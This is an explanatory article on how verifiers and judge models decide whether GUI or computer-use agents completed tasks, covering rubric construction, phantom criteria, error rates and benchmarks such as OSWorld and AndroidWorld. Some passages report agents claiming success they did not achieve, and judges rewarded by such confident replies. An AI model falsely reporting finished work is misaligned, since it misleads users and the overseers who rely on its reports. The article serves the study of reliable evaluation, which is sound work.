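# Rubric-based outcome verification for GUI agents: how judging criteria are built from task instructions

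## What a verifier of GUI agents has to decide

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI model that operates ordinary software through its graphical user interface. A person gives it an instruction in plain language, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and scrolling. After each action it receives a new screenshot and picks the next action, until it stops or runs out of steps. A trajectory is the record of one run, including the screenshots, the actions and any final answer to the user. GUI agents work on websites, on phones, and on desktop systems such as Windows, macOS and Ubuntu.

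A verifier is any system that decides, from the instruction and the run, whether the agent did what the user asked. It can be a short program that reads a settings file, or a judge, which is a model prompted or trained to assess runs. Most judges use a vision-language model (VLM), which reads both images and text. People can do the same work, but runs are long and full of screenshots. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe human labelling as difficult and expensive. Their verifier for web tasks, the Universal Verifier, is one of the main systems in this field.

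### An instruction is not yet a test

*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a method called AdaptRubric for building success criteria, opens with an example that shows why verification is difficult. A user wants a line length of 50 in VS Code, a widely used code editor. The agent sets a related option to 50 and stops, leaving the line length unchanged. The run has failed, but 50 now appears in a plausible field, and the verifiers that the paper uses for comparison check only the number.

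The task "set the current user's line length to 50 characters in VS Code" closely matches one in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a set of 154 test tasks for agents on Windows. It specifies a target (the option that governs line length), a value (50) and a scope (the current user). The scope is easy to overlook. According to the Visual Studio Code documentation page *User and workspace settings*, user settings apply in every window the user opens, while workspace settings belong to one project and override the user's own. An agent that types 50 into the correct field on the Workspace tab has therefore changed the setting for the project instead of the user. Some instructions also specify an output format. One calculator task in *Windows Agent Arena* requires the number of days between two dates to be saved in numdays.txt in the form "X days".

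A verifier also has to decide what evidence would show success. VS Code applies a change as soon as the user makes it and writes the value to a file called settings.json, so the evidence might be in the last screenshot, an earlier one, or the file. These sources can conflict. If the open project has its own line-length setting, the user setting can be correct while the text on the screen still wraps at the old width. Most readers would probably pass that run because the instruction concerns the user's setting, but a verifier that looks only at the wrapped text would fail it.

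Sometimes the screen doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. In a case from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a user on Ubuntu does not want to be bothered by notifications. The verifier first has to translate this wish into the condition that the system's "Do Not Disturb" mode is on. The agent claimed to have clicked the toggle, but the screenshots that the verifier extracted from the run did not show whether it was on. The verifier then ran several shell commands to inspect the system itself and concluded that the task had failed.

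Benchmark designers can settle such questions by hand. For a task about moving the folder for recordings to the Desktop, *Windows Agent Arena* has a hand-written check that reads the configuration file of VLC, a media player, and compares the stored path with the Desktop's path. It also counts a run on a task that cannot be carried out as a success if the agent recognises that the task is impossible. Where nobody has made these decisions in advance, the verifier has to make them. Each checkable condition for success is a criterion, and the written set of criteria and judging rules for a task is a rubric.

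### The verifier as a function

Xiong and colleagues put the problem in a notation that makes the place of the rubric clear. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the instruction, $s_t$ the screenshot at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action that the agent takes there. A run of $T$ actions gives the trajectory

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, s_{T+1}),$$

where $s_{T+1}$ is the screenshot after the last action. In its simplest form a verifier $\mathcal{M}$ takes the instruction and the trajectory and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure:

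$$\hat{r} = \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{I}, \tau) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The hat on $\hat{r}$ marks the result as an estimate. Any criteria that the verifier applies are hidden inside $\mathcal{M}$, either in a general prompt or in the model's own reasoning. AdaptRubric makes them a separate input:

$$\hat{r} = f_\theta(\mathcal{I}, \tau', \mathcal{R}) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the judging model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the rubric, which the method derives from the instruction before the judge gives a verdict. The judge receives the part $\tau' \subseteq \tau$ of the trajectory, which contains at most ten screenshots in the main experiments.

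Having three separate inputs lets us locate a mistake. If the rubric for the VS Code task requires only that some option now shows 50, a judge that reads every screenshot perfectly will still return 1, because the error is in $\mathcal{R}$. In the Ubuntu case, the judge lacks the evidence it needs even if the rubric is flawless, because the screenshots do not show the toggle. A judge with a good rubric and the right screenshots may also misread the screenshots, and better criteria would fix neither this problem nor the missing evidence.

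The formula also has no value to represent doubt. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a trained judge marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the evidence does not yet support a verdict, a second component inspects the application further, within a fixed budget.

Rosset and colleagues start from nearly the same function, but instead of a single bit, their verifier returns an outcome score, a process score and a report that locates the failures in the run. An outcome score, usually 0 or 1, records whether the agent had achieved the user's goal by the end of the run. A process score measures how well the agent carried out the parts of the task, whether or not it reached the goal.

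### Two faults in the criteria

Criteria can omit something the user asked for, and the verifier then passes runs that fail on that point. In the VS Code example, a check on the value alone omits the target, and a check on both target and value would still omit the scope.

Rubrics can also contain requirements that the user never asked for. Rosset and colleagues call these phantom criteria and report that language models frequently produce them when writing rubrics. For example, a VS Code user can change an option in the graphical Settings editor or by editing settings.json directly. A rubric that requires the Settings editor would fail a run that reached the correct result through the file, even though the instruction does not specify which method to use. Xiong and colleagues warn against this in their rubric for tasks that create or modify something, telling the judge not to invent requirements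 about file names, folders, confirmation messages or the path through the interface.

A longer, stricter rubric is less likely to omit a real constraint but more likely to include one the task doesn't have. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a verifier tends to pass failed runs or fail successful ones, so the two errors have to be counted separately.

### Counting the errors

The four counts below come from OmniGUIRewardBench (OGRBench), a set of 1,409 recorded runs on Ubuntu, Android, Windows, macOS and the web, of which 700 succeeded and 709 failed. The verifier is AdaptRubric with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its backbone, the model it runs on. The counts are calculated from the precision and recall that Xiong and colleagues report.

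| | Verifier passes the run | Verifier fails the run | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run succeeded | 623 | 77 | 700 |
| Run failed | 52 | 657 | 709 |
| Total | 675 | 734 | 1,409 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the verifier passes, here 52 of 709, or 7.3%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful runs that it rejects, 77 of 700, or 11.0%. Precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded, 623 of 675, or 92.3%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the verifier passes, 623 of 700, so it always equals one minus the FNR. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 90.6%. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

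Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the verifier and the reference label agree, which is 1,280 of 1,409, or 0.908. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what two raters would reach if each kept its share of passes but chose which runs to pass at random. The verifier passes 47.9% of the runs and 49.7% succeeded, so $p_e = 0.479 \times 0.497 + 0.521 \times 0.503 \approx 0.50$, and kappa is about 0.82. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

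OGRBench is almost evenly split between successes and failures, so it doesn't show how misleading accuracy can be on less balanced sets. Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on two sets of runs with human labels. On 140 runs labelled by their own experts, its outcome judgments had an accuracy of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.64. On 106 runs labelled by annotators from the company Browserbase, accuracy was higher, at 0.88, but kappa was lower, at 0.58. The published error rates imply that somewhat more than half of the runs in the expert set succeeded, but only about one in six in the Browserbase set. A verifier that marked every Browserbase run as a failure would therefore be right about 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

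Precision also depends on this mix of successes and failures. The Browserbase runs had about five failures for every success. The Universal Verifier passed only 8% of the failures, but it also missed 31% of the successes, so roughly a third of the runs it passed were failures. The same FPR lowers precision more when the tasks are harder for the agent, because more of the runs are failures.

### What the verdicts are for

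The most familiar use of a verifier is to produce a benchmark score, the percentage of tasks that an agent completes. This score can depend heavily on the verifier. Rosset and colleagues scored 594 runs of Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft, on the WebVoyager benchmark. The success rate was 74.6% under the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% under the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably between the two, because the Universal Verifier marks about three in ten successful runs as failures on the human-labelled sets. The choice of verifier also affects comparisons between agents. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Fara-7B by 16 points under the benchmark's judge and by 33 under the Universal Verifier.

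Developers also use verdicts to filter training data. An agent that learns by imitating recorded runs should learn from successful ones, so a verifier has to remove the failures first. *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) describes a judge that receives the instruction and the run, summarises what the agent did, gives its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure". The judge is GPT-4o for collected runs and the open model Qwen2.5-VL 32B during reinforcement learning. Precision matters most when filtering, because it determines what share of the kept runs are failures. A false negative only discards a usable run, but a verifier that systematically rejects runs of one kind of task will leave that kind out of the data.

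A third use is choosing among several attempts at the same task. Xiong and colleagues collected ten runs for each of 113 Android tasks and had different verifiers select one run per task. The choice could matter only on the 52 tasks whose runs included both successes and failures. In one test, the verifier went through up to seven runs in order and accepted the first it judged successful. If it accepted none, the last run counted. AdaptRubric's selections succeeded on 64.6% of the 113 tasks, compared with about 53% for a random choice and 69.9% for a perfect verifier.

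The same experiment shows why a verifier shouldn't be judged by its FPR alone. OS-Themis, an earlier verifier that divides a run into milestones, had the lowest FPR in the comparison, 10.8% against 11.2% for AdaptRubric. But it improved on random choice by only 2.2 points, while AdaptRubric gained 11.9. The reported accuracies imply that OS-Themis rejected about 37% of the successful runs and AdaptRubric about 12%, which explains much of the gap. When a verifier rejects a successful run, the search continues and may end with a worse one.

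Finally, the verdict can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a reward more likely. Xiong and colleagues trained a mobile agent with GRPO, a method that rewards a run relative to other runs of the same task, and report that its success rate rose from 19.7% to 23.9% with AdaptRubric as the verifier. If the verifier gives a 1 to the run that put 50 into the wrong VS Code option, training makes that mistake more likely.

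## Choosing between a program, a fixed prompt and a rubric

The criteria for a GUI task can be written as a program for that task, as one prompt that a model judge uses for every task, or as a rubric for that task. To measure how good a model judge is, researchers usually compare its verdicts with a program's, which they treat as correct.

### Programs written by people

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks on Ubuntu, with checks that run after the agent stops. A check may first do some setup, such as saving an open file or activating a window. A "getter" function then extracts the relevant part of the final state, such as a spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the text in a window. A second function, the evaluator, compares this with what the task requires and returns a score. To check that Amazon's cookies were deleted, for example, the getter fetches the cookie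 data from the virtual machine and the evaluator looks for any that belong to Amazon. The agent can take any route through the browser's menus because the check examines only the result.

The choice of getter, evaluator and parameters sets the criteria. For the VS Code task about line length, reading the user's settings file would fix the scope, the option's name would fix the target, and the expected number would fix the value. Someone has to make these decisions, but only once, and every later run uses the same test.

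Reading an application's state can take some ingenuity. OSWorld opened remote debugging ports in Chrome and VLC, created extensions for VS Code, and occasionally needed reverse-engineering tools, for instance to decrypt account information in the email program Thunderbird. If the right answer changes over time, like a researcher's citation count, the getter fetches the current value from the web when the check runs.

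*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) does something similar for 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. Its checks use the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that gives access to files, app databases and system settings. If the task is to send a text message, the check searches the messaging database for a message with the right number and wording. Many apps store their records in SQLite, so the same code can look for added or deleted rows across apps. Where stored state is impractical to read, the check uses the screen instead. For example, one task asks the agent to set a timer without starting it, and the check reads the displayed time from the list of interface elements.

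Each AndroidWorld task is a template that the benchmark fills with random names, dates and texts. The check has to stay valid for all of them, and Rawles and colleagues describe ensuring this as significantly more work than generating the random values. Some tasks combine two goals, such as "turn on WiFi and open an app". The check for this task averages two tests, so an agent that only turns on WiFi receives 0.5, although it has not done what the user asked.

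All of this takes a lot of work. OSWorld has 134 different evaluation functions, and Xie and colleagues estimate that writing and examining a check took about two hours per task, or roughly 740 hours for the whole set. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the whole benchmark, including the instructions, starting states and quality control. For each task, two people who had not written it tried it out, and four further rounds of checking took more than 400 hours. Xie and colleagues still expect that more testing would remove further false positives and negatives.

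The reference labels therefore contain some errors. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper about a mobile agent, lists 13 AndroidWorld tasks, about one in nine, whose task or metric design makes evaluation problematic. The official program's check may not be faulty in all of them, but a judge that disagrees with the program on one of these tasks may be right.

Programs also limit which tasks a benchmark can include. AndroidWorld uses only apps that need no login and can store their data on the device. On a live shopping site, the verifier usually can't query the shop's database. A request such as "make this slide look less crowded" has no stored value for a program to compare.

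### When a program is too strict

In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) criticise two checks in OSWorld 2.0, a later benchmark with complex, multi-step workflows. They write for Scale AI, which has an interest in the argument because it sells training data for AI models and presents its own way of building verifiers in the same post.

In task 010, the agent has to search a mailbox, tell the real approval letter from several decoys and compile a checklist covering ten files. The check makes one comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, a state-of-the-art model scores 0 on this task while two weaker models score 1, which Shi and colleagues call a ranking inversion.

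This example supports a narrower complaint than the one it is meant to support. If the user needs a correct checklist, a single verdict on the finished checklist is a reasonable outcome score, however many steps it took. The stronger model may have made a real mistake in the file, and one task is weak evidence of how models rank overall. The objection to a single verdict is stronger in training, where an agent that got nine files right receives the same 0 as one that never opened its email.

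In Task 018, the agent has to arrange a meeting by email and calendar. According to Shi and colleagues, it scores zero if it takes a slightly different path, formats something differently or is slightly off on the time. Failing it for the path or formatting looks like a false negative, because those details don't matter to the person who wants the meeting. Whether the time is wrong depends on the instruction. An entry for five past three is wrong if the user asked for three o'clock, but fine if they asked for some time in the afternoon. A program can allow for such variants only if its author thought of them.

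A program gives the same verdict every time it checks the same output. When Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three byte-identical copies of one output, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while the program scored all three the same. A program also takes little compute to run, and an agent can't raise its score by ending with a confident message.

### Programs written by a model

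Two hours of work per check is practical for a few hundred benchmark tasks, but a training set may need tens of thousands. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a VLM to write the task and the check together. Given a user role, a skill and some files, the model writes an instruction, the correct result and code that tests for it. For example, it might write a task for an analyst who needs to sort sales data in a spreadsheet. The system runs the test code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and returns the output or any error messages to the model. The model revises its work until the code runs and passes quality checks.

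The resulting reward depends only on the state $s_T$ in which the run ends. If $V_g$ is the check for instruction $g$, then

$$R(s_T; g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V_g(s_T) = \text{True} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Xue and colleagues argue that using code removes the ambiguity of rewards expressed in natural language. The code does specify exactly what it tests, but whether that test matches the instruction depends on how the model understood the instruction. The same model also produces the result treated as correct, so a misunderstanding can end up in both the code and that result.

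A model that writes the task and the check together, though, can choose a task whose result it can test, and it already has information about which files are involved. A verifier that receives a user's instruction has neither advantage.

Sun, Yu and colleagues explain the difficulty in *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on a verifier that inspects the application before writing its criteria. (The system with a trained judge, also called VeriCUA, is unrelated.) If a model writes the script for a "save a note" task from the instruction alone, it has to guess which directory the app stores its notes in and which view would show that the note is still there later, because the instruction doesn't specify either.

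In the VS Code task, a script based on a wrong guess might open the current project's settings file instead of the user's. After a correct run, it would find no change and report a failure. If the project file already contained the value 50, the script would pass an agent that did nothing. Testing the script in a sandbox may not reveal either mistake, because code that reads the wrong file can still run without an error.

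Xue and colleagues have a second safeguard that can catch some of these cases. A reference agent attempts each task several times, and the system compares its pass rate under the script with its pass rate under a separate reward model. Where the two rates differ a lot, people inspect a sample by hand and, if the script is at fault, improve the process that generates the scripts. This comparison would reveal a script that fails every run of an easy task, but it would miss a script that makes the same mistake as the reward model. Similar pass rates can also hide disagreements about individual runs.

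The evidence on checking programs written by a model is mixed. In three environments, Sun and colleagues found them 2.5 to 5.3 percentage points more accurate than a VLM judge that reads the run once, but less accurate than a verifier that first inspects the application. Such programs did much worse in a harder test, where none of 38 failed a document after Shi and colleagues had deliberately changed its most important number.

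### One prompt for every task

A model judge with a fixed prompt needs no task-specific code and no access to the application's files. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several early versions. The judge received the instruction, the list of actions, the last screenshot and, in some versions, the agent's reply to the user. It wrote out its reasoning and then "success" or "failure". In one version, OpenAI's GPT-4V read the screenshot directly. In another, a smaller model described the screenshot and a text-only model used the description to judge the outcome.

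The Android prompt contained no criteria beyond whether the agent had completed the task. The web prompt, although fixed, already contained a small rubric for each of three types of task. If the user wants information, the reply must contain it or state that it isn't available, and the agent must have done enough to find it. For example, an agent that lists a shop's most-searched items without first sorting by number of searches has probably failed. If the user wants to reach a page or change some content, the judge must ignore the reply and examine the actions and the final page.

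GPT-4V agreed with the official programs on 80.6% of runs in WebArena, a benchmark with simulated websites, and with human labels on 90.6% of Android runs. Newer models have exceeded these figures, but the error analysis is still useful. Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge. For the judges based on GPT-4 and GPT-4V, they traced about half to faulty reasoning and about 30% to ambiguity in the task or its success criteria. They counted an error as ambiguity only if the judge had read the screen correctly and reasoned soundly, so unclear criteria may have contributed to other errors too.

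*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapted this judge to train an Android agent by reinforcement learning. Its version used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to decide from the current screen whether the agent had succeeded. The model had to infer what counted as success from a few example runs in the prompt, which people had labelled as successes or failures. It had no rules for individual tasks and no access to the apps' internal state.

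Bai and colleagues report an average error of 2.8% against human judgment, but the user study behind this figure compares overall success rates for each agent, so a low error can hide wrong verdicts on individual runs. A judge that wrongly passes five runs and wrongly fails five others gets the overall rate exactly right. Agreement was closer on shopping tasks, which use a narrow range of phrasings, than on general requests in free-form language. Bai and colleagues suspect that the free-form requests are more ambiguous, which would fit the error analysis by Pan and colleagues.

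In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate reward model for web tasks. The criteria of such a judge come partly from its prompt and partly from the labelled runs it was trained on, and nobody can read the criteria it learned from those runs. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which describes a web agent with a similar training curriculum, gives a prompt for this kind of model. The judge receives the user's intent, the action history and the final screen, and must answer YES or NO. The prompt's wording closely follows the opening of the web prompt from 2024.

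*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) added a step for writing criteria to the judge's prompt. The judge first describes what the screenshots should look like if the agent succeeded. It then describes each screenshot, considers whether the run meets every requirement in the instruction, and gives a score of 0 or 1. If the agent completes the task but later undoes it, the score is 0. The judge receives all the screenshots but not the agent's reply. The system queries the judge four times and rewards the run only if all four scores are 1.

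The prompt includes a worked example that shows how easily criteria can depart from the task. The user wants to back up the emails in a Thunderbird folder to a Google Drive folder, with each file named only by its email's subject. The sample answer lists these requirements correctly, then adds that the emails should appear in the Drive folder, "or at least there should be a saving action performed". That clause would let an agent pass after saving the files in the wrong place. The judge in the example still reaches the right verdict, because the agent never saved anything. The requirements can also vary between the four answers, since the model writes them anew each time.

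Yang and colleagues compared several versions of the judge on runs that they had labelled by hand:

| Judge's input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last screenshot only | 47.5% | 40.4% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| All screenshots and the agent's reply | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% |

When the judge also read the agent's reply, it passed more successful runs but also more failed ones, including many in which the agent only claimed to have succeeded. Agents trained with the voting version did best on the test tasks, with a success rate of 27.2%, against 24.0% for agents trained with the version that read the reply. But even with voting, almost four in ten rewarded runs were failures. Newer backbones do much better on other sets of runs. For example, with Gemini 3 Flash and at most ten screenshots per run, the same method reaches 89.2% precision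 on OGRBench.

A single prompt has trouble handling the agent's reply across different tasks. The judge has to read the reply when the user asked a question, because the answer may appear only there. When the user wanted a setting changed, the reply adds little except a claim that the judge might believe even if it is false. Pan and colleagues wrote separate rules for different types of task, while Yang and colleagues left the reply out. Neither solution specifies which details of a particular instruction the judge must check.

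### Does a strong model need a rubric?

Xiong and colleagues object to using fixed prompts to judge whether an agent completed a task, because the prompts don't adapt to the object, value, scope or output format in the instruction. They also object to judges that work out the criteria as they go, because these can miss a requirement or add one that the instruction doesn't contain.

Writing the criteria down before judging has practical benefits besides accuracy. A person can read the rubric and correct it. The same rubric can also be used for every attempt at a task, which matters when a training method compares several attempts. A judge that derives new criteria for each run may hold two attempts to different standards, and because it sees the screenshots, the agent's actions may influence its interpretation of what the user wanted. However, a mistake in a shared rubric affects every run.

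A capable model may be able to work out what to check from an instruction such as "set the current user's line length to 50" without a rubric. The measured benefit of a rubric depends a good deal on what it is compared with. When Xiong and colleagues removed the rubric from AdaptRubric, with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, F1 on OGRBench fell from 86.6% to 80.7%. ZeroGUI, which combines a well-designed fixed prompt with voting, reached 84.8% with the same model, making up about 70% of the difference. Averaged over eight models, AdaptRubric led ZeroGUI by 1.7 points, and some of that lead may come from how AdaptRubric selects screenshots.

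One result supports the reply more directly. With Qwen3.6-27B as the backbone, the milestone-based OS-Themis, which has no rubric for the task, reached an F1 of 89.6%, against 88.7% for AdaptRubric. However, in an efficiency test with a smaller model, OS-Themis needed about 15 model calls per run, compared with three for AdaptRubric. With Gemini 3 Flash as the backbone, AdaptRubric had the higher F1, at 90.6% against 81.5% for OS-Themis.

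AdaptRubric's lead over ZeroGUI's fixed prompt did not consistently shrink as models improved, so the eight models tested give no sign that better models need a rubric less. The lead was largest, at 3.2 points, with Gemini 3 Flash, which also did best with the fixed prompt, and only 0.2 points with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The comparison leaves out the largest proprietary models, which might well infer the criteria without a rubric. For the models tested, a written rubric usually helps a little, but the gain in accuracy alone would not justify much effort writing one by hand.

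A verifier can also combine these approaches. Scale starts from rubrics written by people, turns every item that a program can test accurately into code, and leaves the rest to a judge. Shi and colleagues report that the programs and the judge agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This figure excludes the items the judge had failed. The table is a rough guide to which kind of check suits which kind of task.

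| Task | Suitable check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The result is a value or file in a known place, and many runs will use the same check | Program written by a person | Rejects valid variants that its author did not foresee |
| Thousands of generated tasks in a controlled environment | Program written by a model, with trial runs and spot checks | Reads the wrong file or setting |
| A short, common action whose result is visible on the screen | Fixed prompt | Overlooks a detail of the instruction |
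| A new request with several constraints, or an application whose data the verifier can't read | Rubric for the task, applied by a model | Omits a requirement or adds a phantom criterion |
| A document with exact figures as well as questions of layout or style | Program for the figures, rubric for the rest | The verifier has to combine two kinds of result into one verdict |

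## Writing criteria from the instruction

For a new request, the rubric writer, usually a language model, often has only the instruction to work from. It has to find the requirements in the user's words, turn each into a condition that a judge can check, and decide how much each condition counts. Current methods draw on earlier web judges that extract a short list of requirements from the task, and on earlier training methods that score text models' answers against weighted criteria.

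### Key points from the task description

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi et al., 2025) introduced WebJudge, a three-step judge for web agents. A model first reads the task description and lists its "key points", the requirements for success. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating. For the VS Code task, they would probably include the line-length option, the value 50 and the current user. The model then picks out relevant screenshots and finally gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the screenshots and the agent's actions.

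The prompt defines a key point as something the task description explicitly mentions, and the model may not infer anything else. This guards directly against phantom criteria, but the prompt makes an exception for words such as "cheapest", "latest" and "highest-rated". The agent must apply these using the website's sort function, so "highest" becomes the key point "Filter by highest". A user who wants the cheapest flight has not asked the agent to sort anything. If the agent reads all six fares on a page and picks the lowest, it finds the right flight but misses a key point.

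The rule does target a common failure. Filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of the errors that the researchers found in Operator, a web agent from OpenAI. A sorted list also gives the judge a screenshot that supports the choice. But the real criterion is that no other qualifying item costs less, and sorting is only one way to show that. WebJudge's final judging prompt for its own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, lets the agent skip a filter if the page already shows every item, but the general-purpose version of the prompt has no such exception.

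WebJudge agreed with human labels on 85.7% of runs when it used OpenAI's o4-mini as its backbone. *StructAgent* (2026) reports 86% for a similar judge built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, which wrongly passed 7 of 150 runs and wrongly failed 14. A stronger backbone can make the judge too strict. When Rosset and colleagues replaced o4-mini with GPT-5.2, WebJudge's false positive rate on their expert-labelled runs fell from 22% to 7%, but its false negative rate rose from 33% to 57%. This may be because a model that follows rules more literally rejects more runs for a missing sort or filter, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

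WebJudge's successor, CUAJudge, extends the method to desktop software. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) kept the step that extracts key points but changed how the judge uses them. The judge must decide on each key point separately and cite the screenshots and actions that support its decision. It also compares the state before and after the run. A run fails if any key point is unmet or if it made a change that the task didn't require.

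On 1,444 OSWorld runs, CUAJudge agreed with the official programs 87.5% of the time, and WebJudge 85.6%. Without the before-and-after comparison, CUAJudge's agreement fell to 86.0%. Averaged over the four agents that produced the runs, this reduced version had about 68% precision and 67% recall, while WebJudge had 62% and 73%. Citing evidence for each key point therefore seems to make the judge stricter, although other differences between the prompts may contribute. Adding the before-and-after comparison raised recall back to 73%.

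Both systems use a flat list of key points, all of which must hold. This suits an outcome verdict because a table booked for the wrong day is no use to the user, even if the restaurant and party size are right.

### Weighted criteria from text models

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained text models on questions in medicine and science that have no simple automatic check. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The prompt asked for 7 to 20 items, and the average was 7.5. In one version of the method, a judge checks each item separately. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight, the reward is

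$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. Pitfalls, which are worded so that avoiding the mistake earns credit, have a weight of 0.9. Another version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating, did somewhat better.

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric: expert guidance, broad coverage, weights that reflect importance, and items that a judge can check in isolation. The last requirement also works well for GUI tasks. A judge can check "the user's line-length option is 50" directly, but would have to reinterpret the instruction to check "the setting is correct".

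Broad coverage is harder to apply to rubrics for GUI agents. One published rubric, on the solubility of boric acid, has an optional item that gives credit for additional examples or more detail about how the acid dissolves. That is reasonable for comparing correct answers, but an equivalent item would be a phantom criterion in a rubric that decides whether an agent completed a booking.

The other obstacle is the need for expert guidance. The model that wrote the text rubrics could see a reference answer, whereas a GUI rubric writer usually has no example of the correct final state. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models trained with the reference-guided rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for human-written rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics written without a reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria could not replace question-specific rubrics, because it missed what individual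 questions required. Gunjal and colleagues left agent tasks to future work.

### Only what the task requires

The Universal Verifier uses points, as the text rubrics do, but writes its criteria from the task alone. Let $e_i$ be the points that a run earns on criterion $i$, $m_i$ the maximum, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of criteria that apply. The process score is

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} e_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} m_i}.$$

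Rosset and colleagues count this score as a success if it is 0.8 or higher. The verifier judges the outcome in a separate step.

A phantom criterion adds to the denominator even when the agent had no reason to earn its points. In one of the published examples, the user wants the agent to find a live music event in Nashville for the coming Saturday on the ticketing site Eventbrite, and then find songs by any of the performers on Spotify. An early version of the rubric writer produced seven criteria for this task, and the improved version produced four:

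| Criterion | Early rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---:|---:|
| Event name, date and time, and venue | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket price, or a note that the event is free | 0/1 | – |
| Link to the Eventbrite page | 0/1 | – |
| Names of all performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for at least one performer on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Three to five songs per performer searched | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to the songs or artist on Spotify | 0/1 | – |
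| **Total** | **5/9 = 0.56** | **5/6 = 0.83** |

The agent earned five points under both rubrics. The user never asked for a ticket price or links, and removing the three criteria that required them changes the run from a failure to a success. Keeping even one of them would still fail the run, because the score would be 5/7, or 0.71.

Phantom criteria can also hide a real failure if the agent happens to satisfy them. A run that earns four of six points for what the task requires scores 0.67 and fails. If the rubric added four easy points that the task didn't call for, and the run earned them all, it would score 0.8 and pass.

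The improved Eventbrite rubric still requires more than the instruction does. It calls for a full list of performers and three to five songs, but the user only wanted songs by any of the performers. These extra requirements did no harm here because the agent met them. If it had named only the performer whose songs it found, and lost the point for the full list, it would have scored 4/6 and failed.

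To avoid unstated requirements, the rubric writer is instructed to base every criterion on what the task necessitates and never to grade on information the user didn't request. What the task necessitates can go beyond its literal wording. For example, an agent that has to book a table must confirm the reservation even if the user doesn't mention a confirmation button. The rule alone can't separate such implied steps from details that would merely be nice to have, so the rubric writer must use judgment.

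Another published example shows that before-and-after comparisons can combine several changes. The agent had to find the cheapest hotel in Jakarta with a rating of at least 8 for a three-night stay, and then the nearest coffee shop. The run scored 2 of 8 points under the early rubric and 9 of 9 under the improved one. According to the example, two phantom criteria account for four of the lost points, but without them the run would still fail, with 2 of 4. The same run also got no credit for identifying the hotel under the early rubric and full marks under the improved one, so the change in score must also reflect a different judgment about the hotel.

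A criterion can also come from the instruction but test something slightly different. If the user asks how many people work remotely, a criterion about the number of remote job postings would accept an answer to the wrong question. Rosset and colleagues set an AI research agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to improve prompts that a human expert had already developed, and the agent added a rule that each criterion must test the exact concept in the task. The rule corrected some false positives, but the agent introduced it together with other changes, so its separate effect on kappa is unknown.

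### One charge for each mistake

In one task, the agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is one letter longer, and looked up Timberlake's net worth. If one criterion requires the right name and another requires Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points on both for a single miscount.

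Rosset and colleagues call this a cascading error. To avoid it, they judge each criterion by what the agent knew when it acted, so an earlier mistake doesn't cost it points a second time. The last criterion therefore concerns the net worth of the member the agent identified, so the agent keeps those points. After writing the rubric, the Universal Verifier checks for dependencies between criteria in a separate model call.

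This helps show where a run went wrong, but a run that gave the user a useless answer can still get a high process score. The user wanted Kirkpatrick's net worth and received Timberlake's, so the outcome is a failure however well the agent searched. A rubric used only for the outcome should still require the final answer to be correct.

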